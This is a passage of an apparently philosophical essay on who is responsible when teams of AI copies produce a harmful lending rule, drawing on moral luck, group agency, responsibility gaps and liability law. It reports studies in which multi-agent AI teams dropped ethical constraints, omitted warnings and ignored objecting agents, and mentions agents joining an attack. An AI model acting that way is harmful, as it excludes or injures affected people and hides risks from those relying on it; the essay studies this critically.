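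The result depends heavily on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that its developers had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of the single agents, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
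| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gap nearly closed with Opus 4.5 in two settings but did not change in the third, so a better disposition can make up for divided work, though not reliably. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification, single agents did better in only some scenarios, including the loan task.

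The agents in these teams had distinct roles and could write to one another over several rounds, whereas copies in a pure consultation tree have only their questions and return a single answer. A copy in a tree cannot drop a colleague from an email list, but R can leave out a warning when it passes on P's answer. The bank also mentioned minorities openly, so at least some of the agents had information that no copy in the lender's tree had. The dropped constraints are therefore a better guide to the lender's case than the ignored emails.

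### Blaming a seat

In these teams, the agents that objected and the agents that ignored them ran on the same model. The copies in the lender's tree are even more alike, because they also share one character and differ only in the question they received. C1 would have picked the same rule if it had received S's question, and S would have voted yes in C1's place. Blaming S and not C1 would therefore mean blaming S for the question it happened to receive.

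This is a case of moral luck, which arises when we judge people partly for things they did not control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in 1976. One kind Nagel discusses is luck in one's circumstances. A man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930, might have become an officer if he had stayed.

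A common reply is that luck affects only our evidence. We condemn the officer because we know what he did, but can only guess what the emigrant would have done. If we could be certain, the reply goes, we would think equally badly of both.

With copies, an investigator can give S's question to C1 and see which rule it picks. If it picks the same one, S's behaviour is just as good evidence about C1's character as about S's own. Anyone who still blames S more needs a reason unrelated to character.

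The best such reason is that people are responsible for what they do, and C1 did not pick the rule. Almost everyone would have done something terrible in some other life, and it would be absurd to blame them all for it. Nagel observes that we judge people for what they actually do, and not just for what they would have done in other circumstances. S was also in a position to ask, before there was a rule to vote on, whether any of the facts were off limits, and C1 was not.

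Williams's example of the lorry driver supports this defence. The driver will feel differently about the child's death than any bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Similarly, if S is Hugh and later learns what the rule did, he has reason to feel that it was his rule, and perhaps to explain himself to the people it shut out. C1 has less reason to do either, since it only voted for the rule.

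This defence shows that the choice of rule was S's and that S should answer for it, but not that S is a worse person than C1 or a worse run of the model. If the lender replaced S with C1, it would get the same rule. An investigator can therefore criticise S's choice while making a single judgement of character about all eight copies.

A critic might reply that no copy was unlucky, because S did not exist before its question arrived and so could never have received a different one. If so, it may be better to treat the eight copies' actions as Hugh's than as those of eight different people. Hugh is then to blame for what he did as S, and C1 is not a separate person who could be less blameworthy.

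Chance raises a similar problem for models. Suppose a model given S's question picks the unlawful rule in 60 of 100 reruns and a lawful one in the other 40. A copy that happened to pick a lawful rule would have done better than S, but it would have had the same tendency to pick the unlawful one, and that tendency is the fault to correct.

The argument weakens as copies acquire their own histories, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. If an agent refuses to join an attack because of what it learned during a long run, it may really differ from the agents that joined, and an investigator can reasonably judge them differently. S and C1 each answered one question, so they had no time to develop such differences.

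## Asking whether the tree itself can be responsible

Even if no copy in the lender's tree deserves much blame, the applicants the rule excluded may still feel that something wronged them. One candidate is the tree as a whole. People often blame a bank or a ministry without having a particular employee in mind, and some philosophers think this can be right even when no employee is at fault.

Philip Pettit discusses a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. In the passage Da Silva quotes, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management, but the courts failed to identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Pettit thinks it can make sense in such cases to hold the company itself responsible.

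### What a group needs to be an agent

Blaming a group that isn't an agent makes no more sense than blaming a storm. In their 2011 book on group agency, Pettit and Christian List require an agent to represent how the world is, have aims for how it should be, and be able to act on those aims in light of what it represents. A crowd running for shelter isn't an agent, because each person wants to stay dry but the crowd has no aim of its own. A company with a board, a strategy and a budget can be an agent.

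A cat also passes this test, so responsibility must require more. In 2007 Pettit set three conditions. The agent must face a choice between options that differ in value, such as a right one and a wrong one. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge which is better, and enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

A sceptic will say that a group's judgement only summarises its members' judgements, so no blame is left for the group once the members have been blamed. List and Pettit base their answer on a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

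### A rule that most copies would refuse

Suppose the lender's tree had checked the rule more thoroughly. Three copies, X, Y and Z, vote on whether the rule is lawful and whether it is harmless. R must send any rule that wins a majority on both questions.

| Copy | Is it lawful? | Is it harmless? | Should it go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
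| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If R asks the copies directly whether the rule should go out, they vote two to one against it. But if R asks them separately whether it is lawful and whether it is harmless, the copies, with the same opinions, vote two to one in favor on each question, and the rule goes out.

If the tree followed the majority on everything, it would be committed to saying that the rule is lawful, that it is harmless, that any rule that is both should be issued, and that this one shouldn't be. To stay consistent, it must sometimes overrule most of its members. List and Pettit take this as a reason to say that a well-organised group has judgements of its own.

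X did want the rule to go out. With only two questions, at least one copy always does, because the rule needs at least four yes votes and three copies can cast four only if one of them says yes to both questions. With three questions, everyone can oppose the outcome. In an example from Pettit that Braham and van Hees examine, a committee of three workers must decide whether staff will give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker says no to a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every question passes by two to one and the sacrifice is approved. Pettit concludes that if the workers' spouses think the sacrifice unfair, they can blame only the group.

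Consultation trees are open to this problem because they split questions by design. A strict tree would ask three copies whether the rule is lawful and three others whether it is harmless, so no copy would answer both. The workers could at least protest that they had opposed the pay cut, but the six copies couldn't say the same of the rule, because none of them formed a view on whether it should go out. Nobody in the tree would notice the conflict either, since it appears only when somebody asks a copy the whole question.

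The dilemma can arise only when copies disagree, either because they saw different material or by chance. If they all think the rule is lawful but harmful, it fails the vote on harm. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of saying yes to each question, independently of its other answer and of the other copies. Each copy would then say yes to both questions, and so approve the rule, 36% of the time. Three copies approve the rule in 42% of cases if the tree asks the two questions separately and in 30% if it asks only whether to approve the rule. With 101 copies, the figures are about 96% and less than 1%.

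Asking separately can give the right result. If the rule is lawful and harmless, the large tree correctly approves it 96% of the time. But if the rule is unlawful and harmful, and each copy has a 60% chance of missing each problem, the large tree also approves it 96% of the time.

It also matters whether R is free to refuse. If R can look at both results and decide for itself, one copy has made the final decision and an investigator can ask whether that copy was at fault. The case for blaming the whole tree is stronger if R has to follow the votes.

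### Whether a member was responsible after all

Braham and van Hees think Pettit gives up too quickly on holding the individuals responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if the choice was their own, it helped cause the outcome, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

An agent can do otherwise without preventing the outcome. In one of their examples, two snipers shoot the same victim at once. Sniper 1 couldn't have saved the victim, because Sniper 2 would have fired anyway, but he is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death. The alternative must also be one we could reasonably demand. If a driver hands his car to an armed carjacker who then uses it in a bank robbery, the driver isn't responsible for the robbery, because we can't demand that he risk his life by refusing.

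Each worker on the safety committee helped cause the pay cut. Each could have avoided this by voting no on all three questions, but that would have meant misreporting their beliefs. If misreporting is acceptable, all three workers are responsible and Pettit is wrong. If it isn't, none of them had a better option and his claim holds. Braham and van Hees say Pettit never settles this. They accept that strategic voting may be fine when people disagree about values or interests, but are more reluctant to accept it from experts whose job is to answer questions of fact.

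The copies are much more like the experts. Y believed that the rule was lawful, so its only way to avoid contributing was to call the rule unlawful. If copies did this whenever they disliked where an answer might lead, nobody could rely on the tree. Y would have an honest alternative if the tree accepted an answer such as "lawful, but I think it would do harm". If the tree accepts only a yes or a no, Pettit's argument applies to Y.

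But the rule was unlawful and harmful, so two of the three copies were wrong about each question. Braham and van Hees mention Frank Hindriks's argument that we may demand a true answer even from somebody who sincerely believes a false one. On this view, X and Y would be responsible for calling the rule lawful. This seems too harsh if neither had a map of where the minority lives.

Braham and van Hees also assume that everyone knows which outcome follows from each combination of actions. Workers on a committee may know this, but a tree's designers usually withhold it from the copies. Braham and van Hees's objection to Pettit is therefore weakest for a consultation tree.

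They add that the verdict can change if the investigator looks further back. A committee member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it if the vote would not have happened without his agreeing to join. But a copy never agreed to join anything and didn't choose how the tree would combine its answers. Looking further back therefore points to whoever wrote the copies' questions and designed the procedure, rather than to X, Y and Z.

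### When the gap can survive any vote

A responsibility void is a case in which a group is responsible for a decision but none of its members is. Pettit's example seems to depend on forbidding members to misreport their beliefs. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte's *The problem of no hands* (2021) proves that if members may vote however they like, voids are impossible when a yes to each question always pushes the decision in the same direction. The vote by X, Y and Z has this property, because saying no never helps a rule to go out. A copy that wanted to stop the rule could say no to everything, and on this theory it is responsible if it could have done so but didn't.

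A void becomes possible when the effect of one answer depends on another. Suppose the tree sends a rule only if it matches the notice that applicants will read. Three copies vote on whether the rule uses postcodes and on whether the notice mentions postcodes, and the tree sends the rule if the two majorities agree. Saying that the rule uses postcodes helps to stop it if most copies say the notice doesn't mention them, but helps to send it if most say the notice does. So whatever a copy says, no other vote would have been at least as good at stopping the rule in every case and better in some. If the tree sends the rule and it excludes the minority, no copy is responsible in this sense.

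Such cases may be more common for copies than the theorem suggests, because the theorem is about voters who know the procedure. A copy that receives only the question "Does this notice mention postcodes?" can't tell whether a yes will help to send the rule or stop it, even if each answer always pushes in one direction. If a copy did not choose the procedure and can't see it, every procedure may look to it like one with no safe vote.

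If every copy is excused, the tree may still be responsible, but only if it meets Pettit's conditions.

### Testing the lender's tree

The original tree of eight copies is arguably an agent in List and Pettit's undemanding sense. It held information about applicants, searched for a profitable rule and produced one. If it also finds a substitute when somebody removes postcodes from the data, that is some evidence of an aim that lasts beyond one answer. But a simple program that searches for profitable rules would do the same, and few people would blame it.

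The tree clearly faced a choice that mattered, since it could have returned a lawful rule. It is doubtful that the tree could judge that choice. R could have asked about the law, and a copy of Hugh could have understood the answer, so the tree had the ability in some sense. But that ability was mainly R's, and an investigator can judge R for failing to use it. It is also doubtful that the tree had control over the choice. The checkers' vote was binding, but they were judging technical soundness, so finding the rule unfair would not have stopped it at that stage.

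A tree that asks X, Y and Z whether the rule is lawful and harmless is a better candidate for responsibility. It considers the questions that matter, and its answers determine what it does. If the copies have the map and the relevant law, it may meet all three of Pettit's conditions. But it would have been careless at most, because it had judged the rule harmless by vote and so didn't intend the harm, as one reading of "malign" requires.

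Da Silva reports Johannes Himmelreich's account, on which a responsibility gap exists when something that is only minimally an agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who had done the same thing would be responsible. The lender's original tree may fit this description if no person is responsible for the exclusion. Unlike a storm, it would then be enough of an agent to create a responsibility gap, but not enough of one to be responsible itself.

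### What blaming a tree would achieve

Even if a better tree met the conditions, it would exist for only one question and own nothing, like a single run. It also couldn't change how it splits questions, because it would not receive another one.

Pettit separates several things people may want when they hold somebody responsible. Da Silva lists blame or praise, final accountability (who ultimately answers for the outcome), and sanctions meant to deter an agent or improve its character. Sanctions are pointless for the tree, and final accountability is of little more use, since the applicants would have nobody to complain to.

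They may also want an explanation. An investigator could build a new tree, give it the old record and ask why the rule went out. The explanation might be very good, but it would come from a new reader of the record. An apology from that tree would be odd, like one jury apologising for another's verdict.

Despite this, the old tree may still be to blame. A murderer who dies an hour after the crime still deserves blame, although nobody can punish him or make him explain himself. Likewise, the tree's short life is a good reason not to bother with sanctions, but it does little to show that the tree did no wrong. People criticize a jury for a terrible verdict without expecting the jury to be punished. They take their complaint to the courts, which outlast any jury and can change how later ones work.

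### A service that outlasts its trees

For consultation trees, the counterpart to a court would be a standing service that builds a new tree for each question. Suppose the service records every run and uses a template for splitting up questions. After the applicants complain, it adds the question "Who would this rule shut out?" to every request about lending. The service has then changed its behaviour in response to criticism, which the tree that produced the rule could never do.

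| What responsibility may call for | The original tree | A tree that votes on law and harm | A standing service that reviews its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice that matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ability to judge it | Doubtful | Yes, with the right information | Yes, with the right information |
| Control over what happens | Doubtful | Yes, if its votes are binding | Yes, if it can change the template |
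| Memory of past answers | No | No | Yes |
| Ability to reform | No | No | Yes |
| Assets | No | No | Only if its owner or the law provides them |

The last three rows are not among Pettit's conditions, but they largely determine whether blame can change anything.

It is less clear whose responsibility this would be. If human staff read the complaints and edit the template, the service is an ordinary company that uses copies as tools. It may be a group agent, but its members are people, and some of them may be at fault. The copies form a lasting group only if they do the reviewing themselves, for example if some trees read the records of earlier ones and rewrite the template without anyone's approval. Such a service would be a much better candidate for responsibility than a single tree, and would resemble a company run by AIs in this respect.

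Braham and van Hees report that Pettit wants somebody to be held responsible because he worries that, if groups can do harm without any member being responsible, people will organise themselves to serve their own interests and escape the consequences. The service's owners may have such interests, though the copies do not. Blaming the service would do little good if the owners could close it after a scandal and open an identical one.

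### Groups of copies with leanings of their own

If later copies in a standing service read what earlier ones wrote, the copies will influence one another, and the service might develop a leaning that no copy has when it works alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) tests whether this happens in groups of agents running on one model.

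The agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know that it belonged to a group.

Calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They then simulated groups from these probabilities. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who wrote the university's announcement of the study.

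In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Group size also affected which word the agents chose. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". A few chance matches early on could decide the word in a small group, but as groups grew, chance mattered less and the way agents responded to their recent encounters mattered more. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups of increasing size chose the same word in 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model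 and the words.

Quadir explains that the researchers use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, and that they do not claim the groups departed from human values. The term therefore sounds more alarming than what the study measured. The researchers also removed nearly all real-world context from the game to isolate the effect of interaction.

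The result supports group responsibility less than it may seem to. Flint and colleagues calculated the group's word from the agents' recorded responses to every history, although nobody could have predicted it from a single agent's first choice. The group's leaning therefore came from its members' dispositions and the way they met. These groups also don't satisfy Pettit's conditions, because settling on a word is not a judgement about what is right.

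The agents also met repeatedly, unlike the copies in a pure tree, so the findings are more relevant to a service whose copies read one another's work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examines opinions instead of words, and separates the majority's influence from an agent's own leaning. In tests on three models with groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence tended to hold steady or grow slightly as groups got larger, and the agents' own leaning to weaken. A lender that had tested one copy, or a tree of eight, would therefore know little about how a service would behave with hundreds of copies reading one another's answers.

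## Tracing responsibility to the people outside the tree

The lender's tree lasted for one question, but several people were involved before and after it ran. They decided what to ask, how to split up the question and what to do with the answer. They missed things too, but unlike the copies, they could have checked.

| Person | What they could foresee | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The lender who asked | A rule chosen only for profit might break lending law | The request, and whether to use the rule |
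| The designer who decided how questions are split | A limit left out of a subquestion will not reach the copy that answers it | The template for splitting questions, what each copy sees, what the checkers check |
| The developer of the model | A model asked for the most profitable option may ignore limits that nobody mentions | The training, and the warnings to customers |
| The firm that offers the service | Some customers will use the answers to decide how to treat people | Which requests to accept, and how much to test |
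| Hugh, if the copies are runs of his mind | His habits will operate in places he never sees | Whether to let anyone copy him, and on what terms |

The lender is the first candidate for responsibility, because the tree only returned a rule and the lender put it to use. A lender knows it is subject to lending law, and an employee could have compared the list of postcodes with a map in an afternoon. If nobody did, the lender was careless. It has a partial excuse, because five checkers had called the rule technically sound and a customer could easily take that to mean the rule was also legal.

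The others have excuses too. The designer never saw this request, the developer never saw the designer's template, and the firm didn't know how the lender would use the rule. If every excuse is valid, the exclusion may be a harm that nobody is responsible for.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual matters because it tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it.

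Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. The manufacturer also could not have removed every such error in advance, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody has enough control over such a machine. He concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

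Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are responsible only if they were negligent, and if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it. The commanding officer would be responsible for a stray artillery shell, but holding her responsible becomes less fair the more the aircraft itself chooses its targets. The aircraft is not responsible either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

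Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to bear full responsibility. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Neither argument fits the lender's tree very well. Matthias contrasts neural networks, where nobody can see what they have learned or failed to learn, with systems built from explicit rules, which people can inspect and correct. The tree is partly like each, because a single run of a model is opaque but the copies exchange questions and answers in ordinary words. Anyone who read S's question could have seen that it did not mention the law. The tree also did not keep learning while the lender used it.

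Sparrow's aircraft knows exactly what it is doing to the soldiers, whereas S did not know that its rule would exclude a minority. This makes the tree more like the artillery shell, for which the person who fires it remains responsible. If the copies are runs of Hugh, Sparrow's argument by elimination also fails at its last step, because Hugh can suffer and so could be punished. But Hugh has an excuse, because the designer arranged for him to see too little of the case.

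### What the designer could expect

One reply to the gap argument is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. Da Silva reports a strong version by Peter Königs, who calls gaps a "philosophical mirage" because harm from AI systems results from their developers' or users' recklessness or malice. But people can be reckless only about risks they could have known of, so the reply depends on what they could foresee when they made the earlier choice.

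Suppose one answer in 2,000 fails the way the lending rule did, and the service gives 100,000 answers a year. The designer can then expect about 50 such failures a year. If the failures are independent, about 95% of years will have between 36 and 64 of them, and a year without any is practically impossible.

Even a copy that knows the failure rate can reasonably expect the answer to be fine, because its own tree has only a 0.05% chance of failing. If every copy stopped to investigate, the investigation would be unnecessary in 1,999 out of 2,000 trees. The designer, by contrast, does not need to know which answers will fail, because one change to the template affects them all. If asking "Who would this rule shut out?" costs 10 cents per answer and prevents 40 of the 50 failures, the designer spends $10,000 a year, or $250 for each failure prevented.

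Matthias rejects this kind of reasoning in a footnote. He accepts that people can predict a learning machine's behavior statistically, but says that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure of 50 does not show that the designer could have predicted this exclusion. But a railway that expects about 50 signals to fail each year can't name them in advance either, and that doesn't excuse it from inspecting its signals. The designer may be to blame for running the service without an easy check, even if nobody could have said which applicants would suffer.

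Matthias allows something close to this in another footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He separates this from responsibility for what a particular lift did. For the rejected applicants, the distinction may matter less than he suggests, because the decision to run the service unchecked exposed them to the harm.

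The designer can learn the failure rate only by testing. If the true rate is one in 2,000, a test of 1,000 answers has a 61% chance of finding no failures, while a test of 6,000 has a 5% chance. The testers must also be able to recognise a failure. If they check only whether each rule is profitable and runs correctly, they could test a million answers without finding the problem. A designer who didn't test adequately can't use the resulting ignorance as an excuse, for the same reason that the doctor who stopped reading his medical journals can't.

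Failures are also unlikely to be evenly spread, because the copies share a disposition. If 500 of the 100,000 requests concern lending and all 50 failures are among them, one lending request in ten fails. A designer who looks only at the overall rate will badly underestimate the danger in lending requests. R could have known that it was dealing with a lending request, so it had more reason for caution than the overall rate implies.

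Tracing therefore works well for a designer who tested the service or should have. It works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may foresee that some customers will leave out important limits, but not which template they will use or what they will ask. It works better for the developer once customers start reporting failures like the lender's.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

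If the designer tested the service thoroughly, added a sensible check and was unlucky, Kiener would still say the designer may have to answer for the exclusion. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fully met that duty. Williams's lorry driver must therefore explain to the child's parents what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it.

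Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them some other way. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect the child becomes a reason to do the next best thing for the family. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add an insult to the harm.

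Kiener acknowledges this argument is not decisive. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and concludes that the driver is not answerable. Even on Shoemaker's view, a designer who learns of the exclusion and sees a reason to change the template may be answerable.

In the lender's case, several people meet Kiener's conditions. The lender applied the rule and had a duty not to discriminate, and the designer and the firm contributed to a rule that they had some duty to make safe. The developer may qualify too, depending on what duties come with supplying a model. Kiener therefore thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that the difficulty is dealing with that abundance in practice. A rejected applicant might receive a letter from each of the four, explaining only part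 of what happened and referring her to the others, and still not learn why the lender refused her loan.

### Volunteers, sceptics and welcome gaps

Somebody could instead agree to take responsibility for whatever the tree does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check" for military robots, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for the robots' actions. The head of the firm could do the same for all 100,000 answers. Rejected applicants would then know whom to approach, and she would have a strong reason to find out what the service was doing.

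It is less clear that signing would make her blameworthy. Da Silva describes a dilemma that Kiener raised in earlier work, about chief executives and commanders who accept responsibility because of their role. If such a person was not at fault, accepting responsibility can't make her blameworthy, and if she was at fault, there was no gap to fill. The head of the firm may be in the second position. If she knows that the service will produce about 50 unlawful exclusions a year and that a cheap check would prevent most of them, she is to blame for going ahead, whether or not she signs.

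Kiener proposes that people can also take responsibility after the event and accept the consequences a fully responsible person would have faced. David Enoch, whose work he draws on, does not think anyone can choose to accept blame. A new head of the firm could therefore compensate the applicants and promise reforms, but she probably could not genuinely apologise for a decision made before she arrived.

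Other philosophers, such as Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), deny that there is a gap to fill. As Da Silva explains the argument, some apparent gaps arise because people think only of blame, when responsibility also includes other practices, such as giving reasons. Being given reasons would help an applicant who wants to know why the lender turned her down, but not one who wants somebody to deserve blame. Da Silva points out that if responsibility comes in several forms, there may be a gap in one form that the others cannot fill.

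Sebastian Köhler and co-authors, whom Da Silva also lists among the sceptics, offer a more exact test. A gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold somebody to account for the harm to a certain degree, but either there is no suitable candidate or no candidate is accountable to that degree. In the lender's case, if a human analyst had drawn up the same rule for the same reason, without knowing where the minority lived, we would probably think him careless and hold his employer to account for not checking his work.

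If the lender and the designer were careless to a similar degree, their combined blame is about right and there is no gap. Applicants may want to blame someone more severely, but perhaps only because a map of the rejections looks like the work of a bigot, an impression that would be wrong about the human analyst too. The test gives a different result if the lender did compare the rule with a map that was out of date through nobody's fault, and the designer had tested the service properly. But then the analyst would probably have a good excuse as well, and the case begins to look like an ordinary accident.

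Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and it can be better to delegate such a choice to a machine than to burden a person with it. Suppose the lender has enough money for only one of two equally deserving groups of applicants. Letting a machine choose would spare an employee some anguish, and the disappointed group might have no good complaint against anybody.

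A lawful rule was available that would have cost the lender only some profit, so the lending rule was not a tragic choice. It would also be suspicious if the lender welcomed the gap, since the lender keeps the profit and the applicants bear the harm.

Delegating a tragic choice to copies of Hugh also loses one advantage of using a machine. In Da Silva's account of the argument, a machine feels no anguish over the choice. Hugh does, so the lender would only be moving the burden from its employee to him. The designer could spare him by splitting the question until no copy could tell that the choice was tragic, but then no one could notice a mistake in calling it tragic.

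### One gap or two older problems

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is. In an earlier version of the argument, Llorca Albareda (2024) distinguishes three views of AI systems. If they are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them as responsible collectives. If they are moral agents that cannot, or are not moral agents at all, the problem is one of many hands.

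This works fairly well if the copies are runs of a model that cannot deserve blame. The remaining dispute is among the lender, the designer, the developer and the firm, each of whom contributed to the exclusion and had an incomplete view of it. This is very similar to the problem Thompson describes with government officials. Oimann and Tollon similarly argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the recent debate corresponds to older ones in the theory of responsibility.

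Matthias's question would remain even if one person trained the model, wrote the template, ran the service and used it for her own lending business, because she might have been unable to foresee what her model would do. The tree would also be no more of a responsible collective than it is when several people fill these roles. Dividing the roles among many people does make Matthias's question harder to answer.

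Copies of Hugh fit the scheme even less well. Each is a moral agent who can bear responsibility, but it doesn't follow that the tree can. The copies also aren't many hands in the usual sense, because they share one character. The nearest ordinary case is one man who does eight parts of a job on eight days and, on each day, remembers none of the other parts. We would ask what he knew each day and who had arranged for him to forget.

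Llorca Albareda also lists features that do distinguish AI systems from other technologies, including their large datasets, the criteria used in training them, and their number. Number matters most for copies, because a habit that would do little harm in one employee can do a great deal of harm in a service that repeats it 100,000 times a year.

### The person who was copied

The original Hugh is the strangest candidate for responsibility. Suppose he let the firm copy his mind and never heard about the lender. He didn't see the request or choose the rule, and he couldn't have stopped the copies once they were running. If someone copied him without his consent, he is a cause of the exclusion only in the sense that the copies wouldn't exist without him.

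If Hugh did consent, Sparrow's comparison of programmers with parents gives him a possible defence. Parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home, because the children make their own choices. But a grown child has had years to become a different person. S had only the time it took to read a question, so whatever Hugh had failed to learn or think about before the copying was still missing when S picked the rule.

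Hugh may therefore share the blame for a fault he could have corrected before the copying. If he had often heard that lenders can exclude people by postcode and never paid attention, that neglect is part of his own past as well as S's. He is not to blame for what a copy did with information it received later, such as ignoring a map.

Kiener's two conditions give a less certain result. Hugh's consent helped to cause the exclusion, so he is answerable if he also had a duty to guard against such harms. A medical study volunteer who learns years later that a firm has used the scan to answer lenders' questions has no such duty, but someone who takes a salary to be the mind behind a commercial service plausibly does, and he should at least ask what the copies will do.

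The scale of the copying also matters. Suppose Hugh overlooks the law in one question out of 2,000. If he answered ten questions every working day, he would make this mistake about once a year, and somebody would probably correct him the first time. The service might make the same mistake 50 times a year, and if every copy starts from the same scan, none will remember a correction. A person who agrees to this arrangement therefore has a reason to examine habits that would be harmless in an ordinary career. But the main duty still falls on the firm, because it can test his copies and he can't test himself 6,000 times.

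### Who would have to pay

A court can order compensation without settling all of this. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) analyse the use of AI agents under US law as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. A principal can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly (negligent selection) or failing to monitor it properly (negligent supervision). Under vicarious liability, the principal can also be liable for the agent's wrongdoing even if the principal was not careless.

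These rules apply at different points in a system of several agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligent selection may cover a person's choice of the first agent, while negligent supervision more naturally covers that agent's choice of others for subtasks. The lender selected the service, so a court could ask what the lender did to check that the service was suitable. When R consulted P and S, the court would ask whether whoever was supervising R took reasonable care. Vicarious liability depends on how much control the principal had and does not normally extend to independent contractors, so a lender that bought one answer from an outside firm could argue that the firm was a contractor.

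The comparison with human agents is imperfect because an AI model cannot agree to act for anyone. Gabison and Xian note that many scholars therefore prefer to treat AI failures as product defects under strict liability. One argument for this is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the lender's case, that depends on what was missing. The designer can most cheaply add a question about whom a rule excludes, but the lender is better placed to know which laws apply and where its applicants live. The two companies could divide the cost in a contract, though the applicants would have no say in it.

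Responsibility is much harder to prove when the agents come from different companies. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. Nobody chose that combination, and the harm may come from how the three interact. Rules about defective components assume a manufacturer chose the parts, and rules about employers assume somebody authorised the work. A court could hold the companies jointly liable, but would have trouble dividing the fault without a record of what passed between the agents.

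California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. This would stop the lender, the designer and the firm from blaming the tree. But as Srinivasan observes of cases with several companies, the law does not specify who should pay instead. Applicants suing a single firm that ran all eight copies would not need to prove whether P or S was at fault, but they might if P and S belonged to different companies.

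Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without giving the system legal status of its own, because the law has never judged intention solely by what went on in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man had to honour a contract to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because his conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. US law also recognises contracts formed by automated systems without human review, and finds the necessary intention in the decision to use the system.

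On this approach, a court could treat the lending rule as the lender's own act without deciding whether the tree is an agent. If the applicants sued under a law that requires intent, the court might still have to decide whether the exclusion was intentional. Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures, behaviour that a court might treat as intentional. The tree's search for substitutes after the lender removes postcodes would be evidence of similar persistence, but only in seeking profit. Attribution also does not settle how the lender and the firm should share the cost when the conduct of the same copies could be attributed to either.

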